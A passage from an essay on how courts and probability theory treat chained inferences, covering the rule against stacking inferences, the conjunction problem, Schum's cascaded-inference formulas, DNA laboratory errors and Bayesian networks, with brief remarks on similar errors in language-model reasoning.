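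The evidence of arson was entirely circumstantial. The restaurant was losing money, and its president had put it up for sale. At 2 a.m. a passer-by saw smoke, then a man walking from the car park to a car and driving off. An investigator found no accidental cause. The company's records were missing, supposedly burned, but a fireman testified that the fire never reached the office where the company kept them. To find for the insurer, a jury would have to infer that somebody set the fire deliberately, and then that the company was responsible.

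The company called this an impermissible pyramid of inferences. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and sent the case back for a new trial. It reasoned that most accepted inferences can be divided into smaller ones, so a court that consistently enforced a rule against drawing one inference from another would never reach a conclusion. It quoted an earlier judge's description of the rule as "legalese fustian to cover a clumsy exclusion of evidence" with little value. But the court said a jury must still ask whether the evidence reasonably supports the final inference, bearing in mind that each underlying inference may weaken it.

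*Evidence—Inference Upon an Inference*, a 1941 law review comment, describes a Missouri case that shows the difficulty with counting inferences. A man had been putting up coloured bulbs outside his house, and he later died of a ruptured spleen. His stepladder had a broken leg, and there was a splinter in his own leg. His insurer divided the claim that he had died from a fall into five steps, starting with whether he had been standing on the ladder, and argued that each needed direct proof. The court rejected this argument and allowed one inference to rest on another as long as the result was not too remote. The insurer's list resembles the long lists of stages that Yudkowsky criticised in forecasting, since almost any conclusion can be made to look like a series of guesses if someone divides it into enough steps.

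According to the comment, Missouri's judges had probably only used the rule as a convenient way to dismiss evidence they found weak. When they found the evidence strong, they said that no piling of inferences was necessary. In one earlier case, a court upheld damages for a man's unwitnessed death under a streetcar. The court inferred from the position of his body and the state of the car's fender that the car had struck him, and from that inference it concluded that the driver should have seen him and could have stopped.

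### Milder versions and where they survive

Rhode Island took its relaxed rule from *New York Life Insurance Co. v. McNeely*, decided in Arizona in 1938. Under that rule, a party must prove the earlier inferences "to the exclusion of any other reasonable theory" before drawing the last one. The Arizona court's reason was practical: it wanted more proof before a court takes away someone's life, liberty or property. It admitted that exact logic did not require the rule.

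Some courts that followed a similar approach required only that the first inference be the most plausible or reasonable one available, according to *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"* (Tillers, 2010). Peter Tillers, a scholar of evidence, wrote these comments for a revised edition of Wigmore's treatise. By the time he wrote them, Arizona itself seemed to have stopped requiring proof of the first inference beyond reasonable doubt.

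The choice between these tests can decide a case. Suppose the first inference is 70% likely, and the second is 80% likely if the first is true. The conclusion is then at least 56% likely, which meets the more-probable-than-not standard for most civil claims. A court that requires the first inference to be the most plausible one would allow the argument, but a court applying *McNeely* would reject it, because a 30% chance of some other explanation leaves room for another reasonable theory.

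Florida's state courts still apply a test like Arizona's in civil cases. In *Miami-Dade County v. Michelle Martin* (2025), a jury awarded $200,000 to a woman who had fallen into an uncovered water meter box. She had to show that the cover had been missing long enough for the county to have noticed. Her evidence was a photograph of brown leaves in the box, taken two months after she fell. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal counted six inferences between the leaves and her conclusion, including that the leaves had been green when they fell in, and reversed the judgment.

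Some of the six inferences overlap. For example, one was that the leaves got in while the cover was missing, and another was that they did not get in while it was on. But the evidence was weak however one counts the inferences. A county employee had testified that leaves often get in through the sides of a closed cover, and nothing showed that these leaves were there before the accident.

Federal courts, even those in Florida, are more permissive than Florida's state courts. They accept an inference drawn from another inference as long as it is reasonable, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. The same argument about a Miami accident could therefore reach a jury in federal court but fail in state court.

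Kansas applies a stricter version in criminal cases. In the Kansas Supreme Court's *State of Kansas v. Tirrell L. Stuart* (2024), Stuart and some friends bought $50 worth of marijuana and went back to his apartment, where some of them smoked. About two hours later, Stuart arranged to buy $200 worth from the same dealer, and shot the dealer when the sale went wrong. The state charged Stuart with *felony murder*, a killing during another serious crime, which in this case was distributing marijuana. It therefore had to prove that he meant to pass on some of the second purchase.

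On appeal, the state argued that Stuart had shared the first purchase and so probably meant to share the second. The majority accepted that a jury could infer the earlier sharing but refused to let it infer the later intention from that, and reversed the conviction. Under its rule, facts A, B and C may each point independently to D, but a jury may not reason from A to B to C to D. Two dissenting judges thought a jury could infer the intention from the second purchase alone, since a friend who arranged it had hoped other people would buy marijuana for her to smoke.

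Taken literally, the Kansas rule bars any inference drawn from another inference, however strong both are. If one inference is 99% certain, and a second is 99% certain given the first, the conclusion is at least 98% certain. The rule would bar that conclusion but not a single inference that is only 60% certain. The majority may have been right that the evidence against Stuart was too weak, but the number of steps does not establish that.

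Colorado's courts treat the stacking of inferences as one consideration among several. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *People v. Donald* (2020) that stacked inferences do not by themselves make the evidence in a criminal case insufficient. Texas's highest criminal court abandoned the rule against stacking inferences in 2007, but the state's civil courts remain inconsistent. In *Knives Out*, Baruch, Fisher and Fisher (2023) urge the Texas Supreme Court to abolish the rule in civil cases too, and report that courts across the country have rejected it. They complain that the Texas courts still using the rule usually apply it as a simple limit of one inference.

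### Links and strands in Australia

Australia's High Court has asked what role each fact plays in the case, rather than how many inferences separate it from the verdict. In *Shepherd v. The Queen* (1990), the defendant appealed his conviction for conspiring to import heroin. Undercover police had testified to hearing him take instructions, accomplices had implicated him, and records showed suspicious payments. He argued that the jury should have accepted each underlying fact beyond reasonable doubt before using it.

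The court rejected this argument and distinguished two structures, which Hamer (1997) examines in detail in *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction*. If a fact is an *indispensable link* in a chain of reasoning, the judge may need to tell the jury to find it beyond reasonable doubt before inferring guilt. If the items of evidence are *strands in a cable*, the jury should weigh them together and apply the criminal standard only to guilt itself. The evidence against Shepherd formed a cable, because the jury could have been sure of his guilt without being sure of every strand.

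An Australian judge, Roden, had already illustrated the difference with figures. If guilt follows from any one of three facts, and each is 90% probable, the probability that at least one is true is 99.9%. If guilt requires all three, the probability is just under 73%, and a fourth necessary fact lowers it to under 66%. These figures assume that the facts are independent. If the three facts were identifications by witnesses who had all seen the same misleading photograph, the chance that at least one is right could be as low as 90%.

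A conclusion may fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt even when every link leading to it meets that standard. The law attaches no number to the standard, but if a jury treated it as 95%, four links that only just met it would multiply to about 81%, as in the notice example. Another High Court judge, Deane, had warned in 1984 that even a minimal doubt about each of four necessary matters "would be greatly magnified in the combination of all." In civil cases, two equally strong links must each be above about 71% for their product to exceed 50%, and four must each be above about 84%.

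A link can also rest on several pieces of evidence, and doubt about one piece need not weaken the link if the others are enough to support it. In *Maleckas*, a murder case from the Australian state of Victoria, the defendant admitted stabbing the victim but claimed self-defence. The prosecution answered that the victim had been sitting down. An eyewitness said so, and the position of a broken chair, the bloodstains and the angle of the wounds supported this. One appeal judge held that the jury had to be sure that the victim was seated, but not of each item supporting it. Another wanted the jury to be sure of the supporting items as well. Hamer sides with the first judge, whose approach fits *Shepherd*.

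Hamer's main complaint is that the High Court in *Shepherd* did not overrule its own earlier decision. Under the leading judgment in the 1984 appeal of Lindy Chamberlain, convicted of murdering her baby, a jury could not infer guilt from any fact unless it was satisfied of that fact beyond reasonable doubt. The court in *Shepherd* read this as applying only to indispensable links. But the judges in 1984 had put aside disputed evidence of blood in the family car and upheld the conviction on other evidence, so the blood cannot have been indispensable. Hamer shows that years after *Shepherd*, lower courts still required proof beyond reasonable doubt for single strands of evidence, such as a defendant's lie to the police.

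### Morgan, Cohen and Tillers

Edmund Morgan multiplied probabilities along chains of inference, leaving out the second term of the rule of total probability. He greatly influenced lawyers, and in 1983 Tillers described his theory as still the most common among judges and textbook writers.

Tillers also objects, drawing on David Schum's work, that multiplying probabilities does not measure how much a piece of evidence adds to a case. Even a slight doubt about whether a very telling fact is true can remove most of its weight as evidence.

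The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen disagreed with Morgan more fundamentally. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), Cohen argued that the law requires near-certainty at every stage below the last. This requirement is hard to explain with ordinary probability. If the first inference is 60% likely and the second is 90% likely given the first, the product is 54%, and a civil court that cared only about the final probability should accept the argument. Cohen concluded that courts must be using another kind of probability.

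Cohen's alternative, *inductive probability*, grades a claim by how many relevant tests the evidence has passed, starting with the most important. For example, dark clouds, a falling barometer, an offshore wind and the time of year might all favour rain. The claim that it will rain then has a grade of four out of the total number of relevant tests. Grades are not frequencies, and a claim with grade four is not twice as likely as one with grade two. In a chain, each conclusion must be reasonably certain before the reasoner can, in Cohen's word, detach it and use it as a known fact in the next stage. This would explain why doubt does not accumulate from one stage to the next.

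This description oversimplifies the law. Tillers replies that most legal authorities do not expressly require near-certainty at the first stage, and the variety among American courts supports him. Even *McNeely*, which comes close to what Cohen describes, presents its requirement as a practical safeguard, so it is weak evidence that judges reason with a different kind of probability.

Hamer adds that Cohen's theory cannot explain how weak strands of evidence combine into a strong case. The theory covers whether a favourable circumstance is present but not how strongly it points to guilt. It led Cohen to write that a court could hardly convict on circumstantial evidence without a known motive, although courts do convict without one. Cohen later accepted a looser standard for the intermediate stages in civil cases, but not in criminal ones.

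Tillers questions the "transitivity of doubt", an assumption that Morgan's theory depends on. Under this assumption, doubt about the foundation of a chain of inferences passes to the conclusion, so the conclusion is always weaker than its foundation. This leaves out evidence that supports the conclusion independently of the foundation. It also requires that people can state the grounds of their beliefs. Tillers doubts that they can, and suggests that someone who lists only the premises they can identify may discount a conclusion too heavily.

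Tillers suspects that the picture of a chain is often misleading, because separate lines of evidence can affect one another. In the notice example, a reader might at first read a smudged postmark as 13 May. If the recipient's diary records the letter's arrival on 5 May, the reader has reason to look again and may now read the postmark as 3 May. The diary is evidence about the date in its own right, and it changes how much weight the postmark deserves. Two lines of evidence can also conflict. When one makes sense only if an accident happened in the morning and the other only if it happened at night, a jury has to choose between them.

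There is still a need to allow for doubt, as Tillers accepts. The objection is to calculating that allowance from one chain of inferences in isolation. Bayesian networks, which represent claims and the dependencies between them, can include this kind of mutual revision.

### The conjunction problem

Cohen's best-known argument against using ordinary probability in court concerns the *elements* of a claim, which are the separate things a plaintiff must prove. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Suppose each element has a probability of 0.6. Each is more likely than not, but if they are independent, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a third element at 0.6, the probability of the whole claim falls to about 0.22. The *conjunction problem* is that the plaintiff seems to deserve to win, because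 each element meets the standard of proof, and also to lose, because the whole claim is probably false.

Cohen's inductive probability avoids the problem, because the grade of two claims together is the lower of their separate grades. A plaintiff who proves each element to the required grade has therefore proved the whole claim. But as Hamer notes, the rule works only if the same series of tests applies to both claims. It cannot be used to grade the claim that a driver will reach the next petrol station while it is still open, because the distance and the opening hours require different tests. Elements of a legal claim will often require different tests too.

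In *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (2017), Schwartz and Sober defend ordinary probability. The paradox arises only if a plaintiff wins by proving each element and the whole claim must also meet the standard. Following Dale Nance's earlier argument, they treat proof of each element as necessary but not sufficient. The jury checks that no element is missing and also asks whether the whole claim is more likely than not. A plaintiff whose claim has a probability of 0.36 then loses without contradiction.

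Schwartz and Sober checked this reading against American jury instructions and found that most jurisdictions do not tell jurors that proving each element is enough. This is less clear where jurors fill in a form with a separate answer for each element. Schwartz and Sober also know of no empirical studies showing that juries gave verdicts to undeserving plaintiffs because of the problem, and they see no case for changing the instructions until there is evidence of harm.

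Another reply is that the problem looks worse than it is because writers usually assume that the elements are independent. Evidence that a driver ran a red light, for example, bears both on whether the driver was careless and on whether the carelessness caused the crash. If carelessness is 60% likely, and causation is 85% likely once carelessness is established, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and the plaintiff narrowly wins. If each element has a probability of 0.6 and we don't know how they depend on each other, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Positive dependence narrows the gap between proving each element and proving the whole claim, but may not close it.

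Some scholars would instead have the jury choose whichever side offers the better explanation. A plaintiff whose account has a probability of 0.36 could then win if the defendant's account has a probability of 0.35. Schwartz and Sober point out that this leaves a probability of 0.29 for explanations that neither side has offered. If most of those favour the defendant, the verdict is probably wrong.

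The conjunction problem concerns the probability that every step is true. A negligence claim requires every element to be true, so if the carelessness did not cause the harm, the claim fails however careless the defendant was. Because the claim cannot hold when an element is false, there is no probability to add for that case, and multiplying the elements' conditional probabilities gives the correct probability for the claim.

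A chain of evidence is different because its intermediate claims are only reasons for believing the conclusion. In the Miami fire, the company may have burned down its restaurant even if the man seen leaving the car park had nothing to do with it. The probability of arson has to include that possibility. A jury that only multiplied the probabilities of the steps would leave it out and underestimate the insurer's case. Juries make the opposite error when they look only at the separate elements of a claim, which would lead them to overestimate the plaintiff's case.

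## Cascaded evidence and the doubtful first step

The probability of arson in the Miami case depends partly on how likely arson was before anyone testified. The likelihood ratio for a witness's testimony measures how much that witness adds. Friedman (1992), in *Infinite Strands, Infinitesimally Thin*, points out that most evidence at trial is cascaded. The facts a jury infers directly from testimony, such as that a man was in the car park, are rarely part of the crime itself, so the jury has to make at least one more inference.

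The psychologist David Schum studied this kind of evidence for many years. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin show how to calculate its likelihood ratio. They first separate a fact from a witness's report of it, because the report may be false.

Suppose a prosecutor charges someone with arson, and a shop assistant testifies that the defendant bought a can of petrol that evening. Call the purchase D. If D happened, the assistant would say so with probability h, the *hit rate*. If D did not happen, the assistant would still say so with probability f, the *false-alarm rate*. A guilty defendant may have bought petrol, which the assistant correctly reports, or may have bought none, in which case the report is a false alarm. By the rule of total probability,

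p(testimony given guilt) = p(D given guilt) × h + (1 − p(D given guilt)) × f

= p(D given guilt) × (h − f) + f.

The same reasoning applies to an innocent defendant, so the likelihood ratio for the testimony is

[p(D given guilt) × (h − f) + f] / [p(D given innocence) × (h − f) + f].

This version assumes the assistant is equally accurate whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Schum and Martin's full formula allows the two rates to differ between those cases.

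Suppose that 80% of people who set such a fire would have bought petrol that evening, against 1% of innocent people. If the jury were certain of the purchase, the odds of guilt would be multiplied by 80. Testimony with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% multiplies them by (0.72 + 0.05) / (0.009 + 0.05), or about 13.

Suppose the assistant instead reports the purchase of an unusual fire-lighting gel, which 8% of guilty people and 0.1% of innocent people would have bought. Knowing for certain that the purchase happened would also give a likelihood ratio of 80, but the testimony gives only (0.072 + 0.05) / (0.0009 + 0.05), or about 2.4.

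| Purchase | Guilty people who make it | Innocent people who make it | Likelihood ratio if certain | Likelihood ratio of the testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 80% | 1% | 80 | 13 |
| Gel | 8% | 0.1% | 80 | 2.4 |

The difference comes from false alarms. An innocent person buys the gel one time in a thousand, but the assistant would wrongly report a purchase about fifty times in a thousand. Almost all reports of purchases by innocent people are therefore mistakes. For the gel testimony to be as strong as the petrol testimony, the assistant's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about five in a thousand.

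Small doubts about a rare and telling fact can therefore remove most of its weight, as Tillers argued against Morgan. Someone who multiplies confidences can easily miss this. Suppose guilt and innocence were equally likely before the testimony. Guilt is then about 99% likely given either purchase. A juror who treats the assistant's word as 95% certain and multiplies gets 94% for both purchases, but the correct figures are 93% for petrol and 71% for gel.

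The juror mistakenly uses the hit rate as the probability that the report is true. Given the testimony, the probability that the defendant bought the gel is only about 45%. Multiplying 45% by 99% gives 44%, and the remaining 27 percentage points come from cases in which the defendant is guilty but never bought the gel.

### What counts as a false alarm

The false-alarm rate is the chance of this particular false report, which can be much lower than the witness's overall error rate. If the assistant is wrong about 5% of customers but could confuse the purchase with any of fifty products, the chance of wrongly naming the gel is only about 0.1%. The testimony is then worth about 40. Likewise, a model that misreads 5% of dates will wrongly report 3 May less than 5% of the time, unless something in the document leads it to that date.

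Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by f shows that only the ratio of hits to false alarms matters. When an assistant who reports 19% of real purchases and 1% of imaginary ones does report a purchase, that report is exactly as strong as one from an assistant with rates of 95% and 5%. Schum and Martin make a similar point using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can observe something from how ready they are to report it. A poor observer who is reluctant to testify can provide evidence as strong as that of a good observer who is eager to testify.

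The ratio of the witness's hit rate to their false-alarm rate also limits how strongly the testimony can support guilt. With rates of 95% and 5%, the testimony's likelihood ratio can't exceed 19, even if the reported fact would prove guilt conclusively.

Hearsay adds another source of error. Suppose the assistant did not see the purchase but is repeating what a colleague said, and each has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the assistant's errors depend only on what the colleague said, the combined hit rate is 90.5% and the combined false-alarm rate is 9.5%. The likelihood ratio for the petrol testimony falls from about 13 to about 7, and the ratio for the gel testimony falls from 2.4 to 1.7.

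### Weak links and rare events

Schum and Martin find that the position of a weak link in a chain of reasoning makes no difference if each claim depends only on the claim next to it on the way to the conclusion. Under this condition, which they call *complete conditional independence*, the whole chain is never stronger than its weakest link. Doubt at the bottom of the chain then does no more damage than doubt at the top, though people sometimes expect it to because everything else rests on the bottom.

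*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) reports an experiment for the US Army that used problems that make this easy to check. One urn holds 95 red balls and 5 blue ones, and the other holds 5 red and 95 blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a ball, and an agent who tells the truth 60% of the time reports that it is red. The probability of that report is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 for the mostly red urn and 0.41 for the other, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.44.

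If we swap the figures, so that the urns are split 60 to 40 and the agent is truthful 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is still 1.44, slightly below the ratio of 1.5 for the 60% link alone.

The urn problem is symmetrical, since red and blue have the same error rates. But position does matter when a chain contains a rare event. Schum and Martin find that a rare event weakens the inference more when it is near the conclusion than when it is near the evidence.

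Suppose police find a receipt for the gel among the defendant's papers. If 80% of people who buy the gel keep a receipt, and 1% of other people have one for some innocent reason, the receipt is worth about 6.8. A shop's loyalty-card record of a petrol purchase is worth about 36 if such a record exists for 8% of people who bought petrol and, through error, for 0.1% of those who did not.

Both chains have the same two links, each worth 80 on its own. But in the gel example the purchase is the rare event, and stray receipts are ten times as common as innocent purchases. In the petrol example the record is the rare event, and stray records are also rare.

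### When support does not carry through

Schum and Martin show that a witness's testimony can make it more likely that the defendant was at the scene without making guilt more likely, even when being at the scene makes guilt more likely. Whether the testimony makes guilt more likely depends on what else we know about the witness.

Suppose the witness is the defendant's brother. If the defendant was at the scene for an innocent reason, the brother will usually say so, but he will usually keep quiet if the defendant was there and committed the crime. The table gives figures for 2,000 such cases, half of them with guilty defendants.

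| | At the scene | Brother says so, correctly | Elsewhere | Brother says they were at the scene, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 guilty defendants | 900 | 180 | 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 innocent defendants | 300 | 270 | 700 | 35 |

Overall, 60% of the defendants were at the scene, compared with 92% of the 490 whom the brother places there, so his testimony strongly supports their presence. Presence in turn supports guilt, because 75% of the 1,200 defendants who were there are guilty, compared with 50% of all defendants. Yet only 185 (38%) of the 490 defendants whom the brother places at the scene are guilty, so his testimony is evidence of innocence. His silence is slight evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

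Schum and Martin find that a witness who refuses to answer or claims not to remember can sometimes provide stronger evidence than one who answers clearly.

The same failure occurs in the card example, where two probable links led to an improbable conclusion. A card drawn at random has a 38% chance of being between 6 and 10. Learning that it is between 2 and 6 lowers that chance to 20%, even though each link on its own raises a probability from 38% to 60%.

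Shogenji's *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) gives a condition that restores the expected result. It holds if the middle claim *screens off* the evidence from the conclusion, meaning that the two are conditionally independent whether the middle claim is true or false. With α and β as before, the probability of the conclusion is then β + (α − β) × p(middle claim), with or without the evidence. Subtracting one case from the other gives

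change in the conclusion = (α − β) × change in the middle claim.

If the evidence raises the probability of the middle claim, and the middle claim supports the conclusion, both factors are positive. In the petrol example, which starts from an even chance of guilt, the testimony raises the probability of the purchase by about 52 percentage points. Since α − β is 0.82, the probability of guilt rises by about 43 points. The factor α − β also determined how quickly the first claim's influence faded along a chain.

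The brother's testimony does not meet the condition, because 75% of all defendants who were at the scene are guilty, compared with 40% of those whom the brother correctly places there.

Roche notes that support also carries through under a weaker condition, which is that the evidence does not count against the conclusion whether the middle claim is true or false. The condition must cover both cases here because support can otherwise fail when the middle claim is false. Covering only the true case was enough to make the product of two links a minimum for the conclusion's probability.

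Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) report in *Screening off generalized* that Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober proved a matching result about causes in 1983. They also conjecture that Reichenbach may already have known that screening off lets support pass from one step to the next.

### A DNA match and a laboratory error

DNA evidence shows how much the first link can matter when the second is extremely strong. Suppose a laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA profile matches a sample from a crime scene. Even if the profiles do match, the sample may have come from someone else with the same profile. The *random match probability*, the chance that an unrelated person has that profile, can be as low as one in a billion. But the laboratory may also have swapped two samples, contaminated one or misread the results. The *false-positive probability* is the chance that it reports a match between profiles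 that differ.

In terms of the earlier formula, the fact D is a real match between the profiles. If the suspect is the source, the profiles certainly match. If we also assume that the laboratory never misses a real match, the likelihood ratio is

1 / [random match probability + false-positive probability × (1 − random match probability)].

If the random match probability is one in a billion and the false-positive probability is one in a thousand, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, while a match known to be real would have a likelihood ratio of a billion. If the random match probability were one in a million, the reported match would still have a likelihood ratio of 999, so the more discriminating test adds almost nothing.

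The effect on the verdict depends on the other evidence. Suppose the police found the suspect by searching a database and have little other evidence, so the odds before the match are 1 to 1,000.

| False-positive probability | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the suspect is the source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
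| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

With a false-positive probability of one in a thousand, there is an even chance that the suspect is the wrong person. Concluding that the match is 99.9% certain to be real would repeat the mistake in the blood example. If other evidence had already put the odds of a real match at 2 to 1, the same report would raise them to 2,000 to 1.

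The false-positive probability varies from case to case. For example, a laboratory is less likely to swap two samples if it tests them months apart, as often happens in database searches, but it can still misread a result.

One such mistake helped convict Timothy Durham of rape in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1993, although eleven witnesses had placed him in another state at the time. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's and mistook the mixture for a single profile that matched Durham's. Later tests ruled him out, and he left prison in 1997.

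When the first step of a language model's reasoning reports a rare find, that report can be doubtful even if the step is usually accurate. Suppose the model searches a thousand contracts for the only one with a particular clause. If it never misses the clause but wrongly reports it in one in a thousand of the contracts that lack it, it will flag the right contract and, on average, about one wrong one. A flagged contract therefore has only about an even chance of containing the clause, even though the model classifies 99.9% of contracts correctly.

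### Two witnesses to the same fact

A second witness can help with a doubtful first step, but the weight of the two together is not the product of their separate weights. Suppose a customer in the queue also testifies that the defendant bought petrol, with the same rates of 95% and 5% as the assistant. Suppose too that their errors are independent once we know whether the purchase took place. Each witness alone has a weight of 13. The product is about 170, but knowing for certain that the purchase took place would have a weight of only 80.

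The correct figure for both witnesses is about 63. After the assistant's testimony, the jury already has good reason to believe the purchase happened, so the customer's testimony multiplies the odds by only about 4.8. Schum and Martin call this *corroborative redundancy*. A related kind, *cumulative redundancy*, arises when witnesses report different but connected facts. If one witness says the defendant was at the scene, testimony from another who found the defendant's coat there adds little.

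Counting the witnesses separately can also understate their joint weight. If both report the gel, the assistant's testimony alone is worth 2.4, but the two together are worth about 22, far more than 2.4 × 2.4. The assistant's testimony makes the purchase much less surprising, so the customer's testimony is then worth about 9. This agrees with Schum and Martin's finding that when an event is rare, the first witness must be more credible before the next one becomes worthless.

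*A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) extends the calculation to any number of witnesses, including witnesses who disagree. If the customer says there was no purchase, and each witness has rates of 95% and 5%, their testimony cancels out exactly.

All these figures hold only if the witnesses' errors are independent. If the customer is only repeating what the assistant said, the customer adds no evidence. Repeating the laboratory test in Durham's case could have produced the same mistake, and repeated answers from one language model could also share a mistake.

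### How people weigh a chain of evidence

Schum and Martin also tested whether people weigh such evidence consistently. Over five and a half weeks, twenty students at Rice University, none of whom had taken a college course in probability, read written testimony from twelve invented criminal cases. They first gave one likelihood ratio for each case as a whole, then one for each main piece of testimony, and finally 332 probabilities for the links within the testimony. Schum and Martin combined the separate judgements using the formulas.

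The students' whole-case judgements agreed with their own combined item-by-item ratios on whether the evidence favoured guilt or innocence in only 55% of comparisons. The students also saw the evidence as weaker when they judged a whole case. When the evidence favoured guilt, the median ratio was 2 for whole cases, 5 for the combined items and 10 for the detailed probabilities.

In four places, a witness repeated the testimony of another witness who was about equally credible. When the students judged each item as a whole, they gave the repeated testimony about the same weight as the original, with slopes relating the two weights that ranged from 0.84 to 1.16, where 1 means equal weight. The slopes calculated from their detailed probabilities ranged from 0.17 to 0.66. Schum and Martin conclude that the students counted the same evidence twice. The students' own probabilities support this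 conclusion because they implied that the repeated testimony should count for less. Equal weights alone would not establish it, since a second witness to a rare event can deserve as much weight as the first.

The students had even more trouble with contradictions. Each of the twenty students judged six pairs of witnesses who contradicted each other. In 57 of these 120 judgements, students ignored the later witness or treated the contradiction as support for the earlier one, although their detailed probabilities implied otherwise.

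The experiment cannot show which judgements were right, because nobody knows the true weight of evidence in an invented case. Breaking the task into smaller parts also did not always make the students agree more. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement about how the twelve cases ranked was 0.17 for whole-case judgements, 0.54 for the combined items and 0.29 for the detailed probabilities.

Johnson's urn problems do have correct answers. Agents who were between 60% and 100% reliable reported samples of five balls to twenty-one soldiers, who gave odds on which urn the balls came from. Most soldiers seem to have worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied them by the agent's reliability. This rule explained 67% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 10.5% for the Bayesian calculation.

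For a report of one red ball from the 95-to-5 urns by a 60% reliable agent, the soldiers' rule gives 19 × 0.6, or odds of about 11 to 1. The correct odds are 1.44 to 1, because the ball might have been blue, a possibility the rule leaves out. The soldiers also greatly underestimated how much several balls of one colour reveal. The two mistakes partly offset each other, but the second usually left the soldiers' odds too low. Their odds were generally too high only when the agent was least reliable.

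Psychologists in the 1970s also studied a different shortcut, the *best-guess* strategy, which gave *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) its title. As Johnson describes it, people who use this strategy concentrate on the most likely claim at one stage and tend to ignore the alternatives at the next. In the strategy's pure form, they treat that claim as certain. Cohen's account of legal reasoning allows a similar move, but only once a claim is close to certain. Johnson distinguishes best-guess reasoning from what the soldiers did, because the soldiers reduced their odds to allow for an unreliable agent.

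Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an enemy division is armoured. A blurred photograph makes it 70% likely that a particular company is a tank company. The company's battalion is 70% likely to be armoured if the company is a tank company, and 30% if not. The division is 80% likely to be armoured if the battalion is, and 30% if not. If each stage depends only on the one before, the battalion is 58% likely to be armoured and the division 59%.

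An analyst who takes the best guess at each stage will say 80%, however many uncertain stages came before. That is too high because it ignores the uncertainty in those earlier stages. Multiplying the probabilities, as Morgan did, gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 39%, which is too low. A language model makes the best-guess mistake when it writes its most likely interpretation into its chain of reasoning and then treats it as fact.

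Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, gave 18 soldiers 24 problems of this kind. The soldiers had to identify a division from information about a company, a battalion or the division itself, using probabilities that the researchers supplied. Their answers became more overconfident as the number of stages between the information and the conclusion increased. Schum and Martin's students gave less weight to evidence further from the conclusion, but the soldiers' results suggest that people do not reduce the weight enough.

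Johnson and Halpin also tried letting a computer combine the stages. Intelligence officers read 50 messages about a fictional enemy and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Those who used the computer tended to identify the enemy's actual plan earlier than those who didn't. Officers also did better when they judged each message against the nearest intermediate claim rather than directly against the enemy's plan. Johnson and Halpin warn that these comparisons may be biased, because they had given the officers the probabilities for the intermediate stages.

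## Bayesian networks for reasoning that branches and joins

A *Bayesian network* extends the arithmetic of a chain to reasoning that branches and joins. It consists of a diagram and a set of tables. In the diagram, each claim is a *node*, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second depends directly on the first. The arrows may not form a loop. A claim's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it, and its table lists its probability for every combination of true and false parents. A claim with no parents has only a *prior*, its probability before any evidence.

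Di Bello (2026), in *Events and Identity in Probabilistic Models of Legal Evidence*, sets out the central assumption that once we know whether a claim's parents are true, only nodes downstream of the claim can give more information about it. The other conditions in the chain rule then make no difference and can be dropped, so the probability of any complete combination of claims is the product of one entry from each table.

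In a small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arrows run from "the suspect is the murderer" to two items of evidence. The prior probability of the suspect's guilt is 1%.

| Evidence | Probability if the suspect is the murderer | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type matches the crime stain | 100% | 6.3% |
| Witness reports seeing the suspect near the scene | 70% | 40% |

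Suppose the blood matches. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.063, or about 16, so the probability of guilt rises from 1% to about 14%. This increase passes down the other arrow and raises the chance that the witness will report seeing the suspect from 40% to 44%, although blood types have no effect on what witnesses see. The probability of guilt then rises to 22% if the witness reports seeing the suspect, or falls to 7% if the witness reports not seeing them.

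Information therefore travels both along the arrows and against them. Di Bello notes that reversing an arrow changes only which conditional probabilities the tables must contain. Many analysts draw arrows from events to the evidence those events produce.

### The notice example with a shared page

Whether the notice was late depends on three facts: the length of the period, the day it began and the day the notice went out. The model wrote them one after another, but in a network they are separate nodes, each with an arrow directly to the conclusion.

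Suppose each premise is 95% likely to be true, and that errors in them are independent. The table for the conclusion has eight rows, one for each combination of true and false premises. If all three are true, the notice was certainly late, so that row contains 100%. (The earlier 95% for step 4 expressed doubt about the model's arithmetic, which this network leaves out.) Let the other seven rows contain 60%, the earlier figure for a notice that was late despite an error. The all-steps probability is 0.95³, or about 0.857, and the answer probability is

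0.857 + 0.143 × 0.6 ≈ 0.943.

Now suppose the model read both the length of the period and its start date from one badly scanned page. The network needs a new node for whether the page is legible, with arrows to those two premises. The page has a 90% chance of being legible, in which case the model reads both items correctly. If the page is illegible, the model has a 50% chance of getting each item right, independently of the other. Each premise is still 95% likely to be true, but the chance that both are true rises from 90.25% to 92.5%. The all-steps probability rises to 0.925 × 0.95, or about 0.879, and the answer probability rises to about 0.952.

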